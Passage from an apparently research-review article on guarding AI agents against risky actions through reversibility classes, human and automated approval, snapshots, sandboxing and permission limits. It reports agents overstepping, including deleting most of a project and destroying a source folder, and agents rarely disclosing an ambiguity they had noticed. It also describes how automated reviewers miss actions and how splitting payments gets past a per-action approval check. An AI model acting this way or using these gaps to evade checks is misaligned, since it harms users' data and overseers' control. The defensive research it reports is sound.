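| R2, compensable | A known remedy at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Compensable | Compensation at a loss |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | None | None |
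| R4, irreversible | Not possible | Never act autonomously | Irreversible | Irreplaceable or external effect |

Calls that the classifier doesn't recognise get R4. An operator can lower some calls to R1 by saving the earlier state first. The operator must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the save fails, the call returns to its original class. A deletion's class can therefore depend on whether its backup is confirmed.

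All 738 checks of the rules gave the expected class, but the expectations came from the rules themselves. It is more informative to compare the registry's classes with those derived from hints that developers can attach to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The two differed for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry required, and for 41 it would have required one that the registry didn't.

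Sufi also re-rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and matched the registry on only 75. Of the 31 tools listed in the registry as restorable (R1), Sufi agreed on one and rated the rest as harder to undo. This is the most worrying disagreement, because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Neither set of ratings is ground truth, so these figures are not strictly error rates.

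Waghmare and Sufi then applied the policy to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could trace 29 successful attacks to an action, and the policy would have paused that action in all 29. A simpler rule that requires approval before any write would have paused 18. The policy would have paused the other 11 because it treats web retrieval as a possible leak. In the harmless runs, the policy would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or more than one in five. The simpler rule would have required it for 1,895, so the classes didn't reduce interruptions.

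### Asking a person

When a check finds that an action is high-stakes, the system can ask a person to approve it, but people often approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and each received one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. They caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

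Pauses are worth less when reviewers miss mistakes. In the database example, the loss needed to justify a pause rises from $5,000 with a perfect reviewer to about $36,800 with one who catches 13.6% of mistakes and $100,000 with one who catches 5%. Pausing on all 100 deletions in the earlier example would then cost about $43,800 instead of $500, nearly all of it from mistakes the reviewers approved.

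The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which may mean they read a plan more closely than a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates reviewers who tire as prompts accumulate and concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter.

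Another model can review the actions instead. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It does less well on real cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

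That version read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, partly to protect it from malicious text, so it could miss a result showing that a database was live. Anthropic has since given the reviewer the current state of a code repository before commands that could discard unsaved work, which is a small check on consequences. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Given the results with testers, that advice makes sense only if requests for review are rare enough for people to read them.

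### Abstaining for a stated reason

An agent can also delay its next call until it has resolved a specific problem. In *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), the agent's response depends on what is missing. If the request lacks a required detail, the agent asks for it. If the agent can't confirm the state of the system, it makes one limited check and hands over to a person if that fails. If the user hasn't approved a consequential action, the agent describes the consequences and asks for approval.

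One study tested seven models on 120 hazardous tasks and 24 tasks that the user had clearly authorised. By default, GPT-4o blocked 53.3% of the hazardous tasks and completed 19 of the authorised ones. When told to be cautious, it blocked 83.3% but completed only one authorised task. When separate software enforced checks before each tool call, it blocked 90.0% and completed 22. Across all seven models, this enforcement blocked 87.5% to 90.8% of hazardous tasks and allowed 75% to 92% of authorised ones.

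The tasks were simulated and the models are not the newest, but the comparison is a good argument for putting such checks in software. These checks still depend on a policy that specifies which tools need approval, and one that lists only "delete database" has the same weakness as any fixed label.

### Taking a snapshot first

A snapshot reduces L, so it helps even if nobody notices the mistake. Suppose a snapshot costs $1. Taking one for each of the 50 databases without a backup costs $50 and leaves about $200 in expected losses across all 100 deletions. The total of $250 is lower than that of any policy in the earlier table.

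*CoAgent* (2026) gives each tool a part that saves whatever an undo would need, a part that performs the action and, where possible, a part that reverses it. Before a command drops a database, for example, the first part saves the database's structure and rows. Sending external email and making payments can't be reversed, so the system marks the tools that do these things as unrecoverable.

For some commands, the safest way to learn the consequences is to run them first where their effects aren't final. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. They found that command filters often fail because a command's text is a poor guide to its effects. Blocking the usual delete command doesn't stop a Python script from deleting files, and approving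 a routine-looking request to run a script permits whatever the script contains.

YoloFS holds all file changes in a separate layer, shows the agent what each command changed, and applies nothing until the user agrees. In tests on 11 tasks where an ordinary command secretly destroyed files, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten without YoloFS, but noticed and undid it in eight with YoloFS. Claude Code accepted the changes in the other three, though the user could still reject them. In one of these, it treated the deletion of a source folder as a normal part of deployment. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS also reduced requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. It covers only local files, so it can't hold back an email or a command to a remote database.

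Restoring a snapshot can destroy data. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases. Merging the versions kept the later edits when the changes were in separate paragraphs. When the changes were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict.

### Narrowing permissions

Permission limits cap the damage even when an action is misjudged. But they are hard to set in advance for varied work, and people remove limits that get in their way. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

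*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often leave users to choose between approving each action and relying on an automated reviewer they can barely control. YoloFS offers a middle option by pausing a command when it tries to reach a file that no rule covers and prompting the user about that file. The user's answer can become a lasting rule that the agent can't change.

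### When the records are incomplete

How well a consequence check works depends on the records it uses. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions such as cancelling a named customer's reservation when two reservations matched. When the search tool listed both matches, 36 earlier models went ahead in 20% of runs. When it showed only one and stated that there were two, they went ahead in 54%.

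Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead in either case. But when the tool showed one match and no sign of the other, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that the detection limit also applies to an agent's own lookups. If the lookups return the same results for one match as for two, the agent will act without asking just as often when there are two matches as when there is one.

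The researchers also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a customer-service benchmark. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the customer's street, models completed tasks about as often as they did when only one customer had that name and postcode.

When Zhao and colleagues added an undo tool that made the action reversible, agents that had previously held back acted more often, but the tool didn't make the agents more likely to disclose uncertainty. Of the 12 agents that went ahead despite having identified a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

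### Harm from many small steps

A check that looks at one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful series. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, splitting a payment into small pieces always got past the approval policy when there was no limit on the total. Adding a limit on the total stopped it every time.

An agent that applies the expected-loss rule to each action separately can miss a large risk that the actions share. Suppose it makes 200 payments of $4,999, each just below the $5,000 threshold for a pause. A pause costs $5, and each payment has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If those chances are independent, no single payment is worth checking. But if all 200 payments rest on the same belief about who should receive the money, there is a 0.1% chance of losing nearly $1,000,000. One pause before the first payment could avoid an expected loss of about $1,000. The check should therefore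 cover all the actions that depend on one assumption.

POLAR's score has this weakness because it depends only on the weakest step. A sequence of 100 steps that each score 0.81 passes as easily as one such step. The software does add up the losses, but only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

### Effects that no backup undoes

Restoring a backup can recover lost data, but it can't undo a leak. Leaked secrets account for 17% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection. Because YoloFS can't undo a read, it requires permission before an agent reads a protected file.

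Whether a message discloses anything depends on what the agent has already read. A tool that sends a harmless status report at the start of a session can leak the customer list once the agent has opened that list. After the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's policy assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. The rule doesn't examine the message's contents, so it also stops harmless messages. In 21 harmless runs in a simulated workplace chat, it increased the number of approval requests from 34 to 47.
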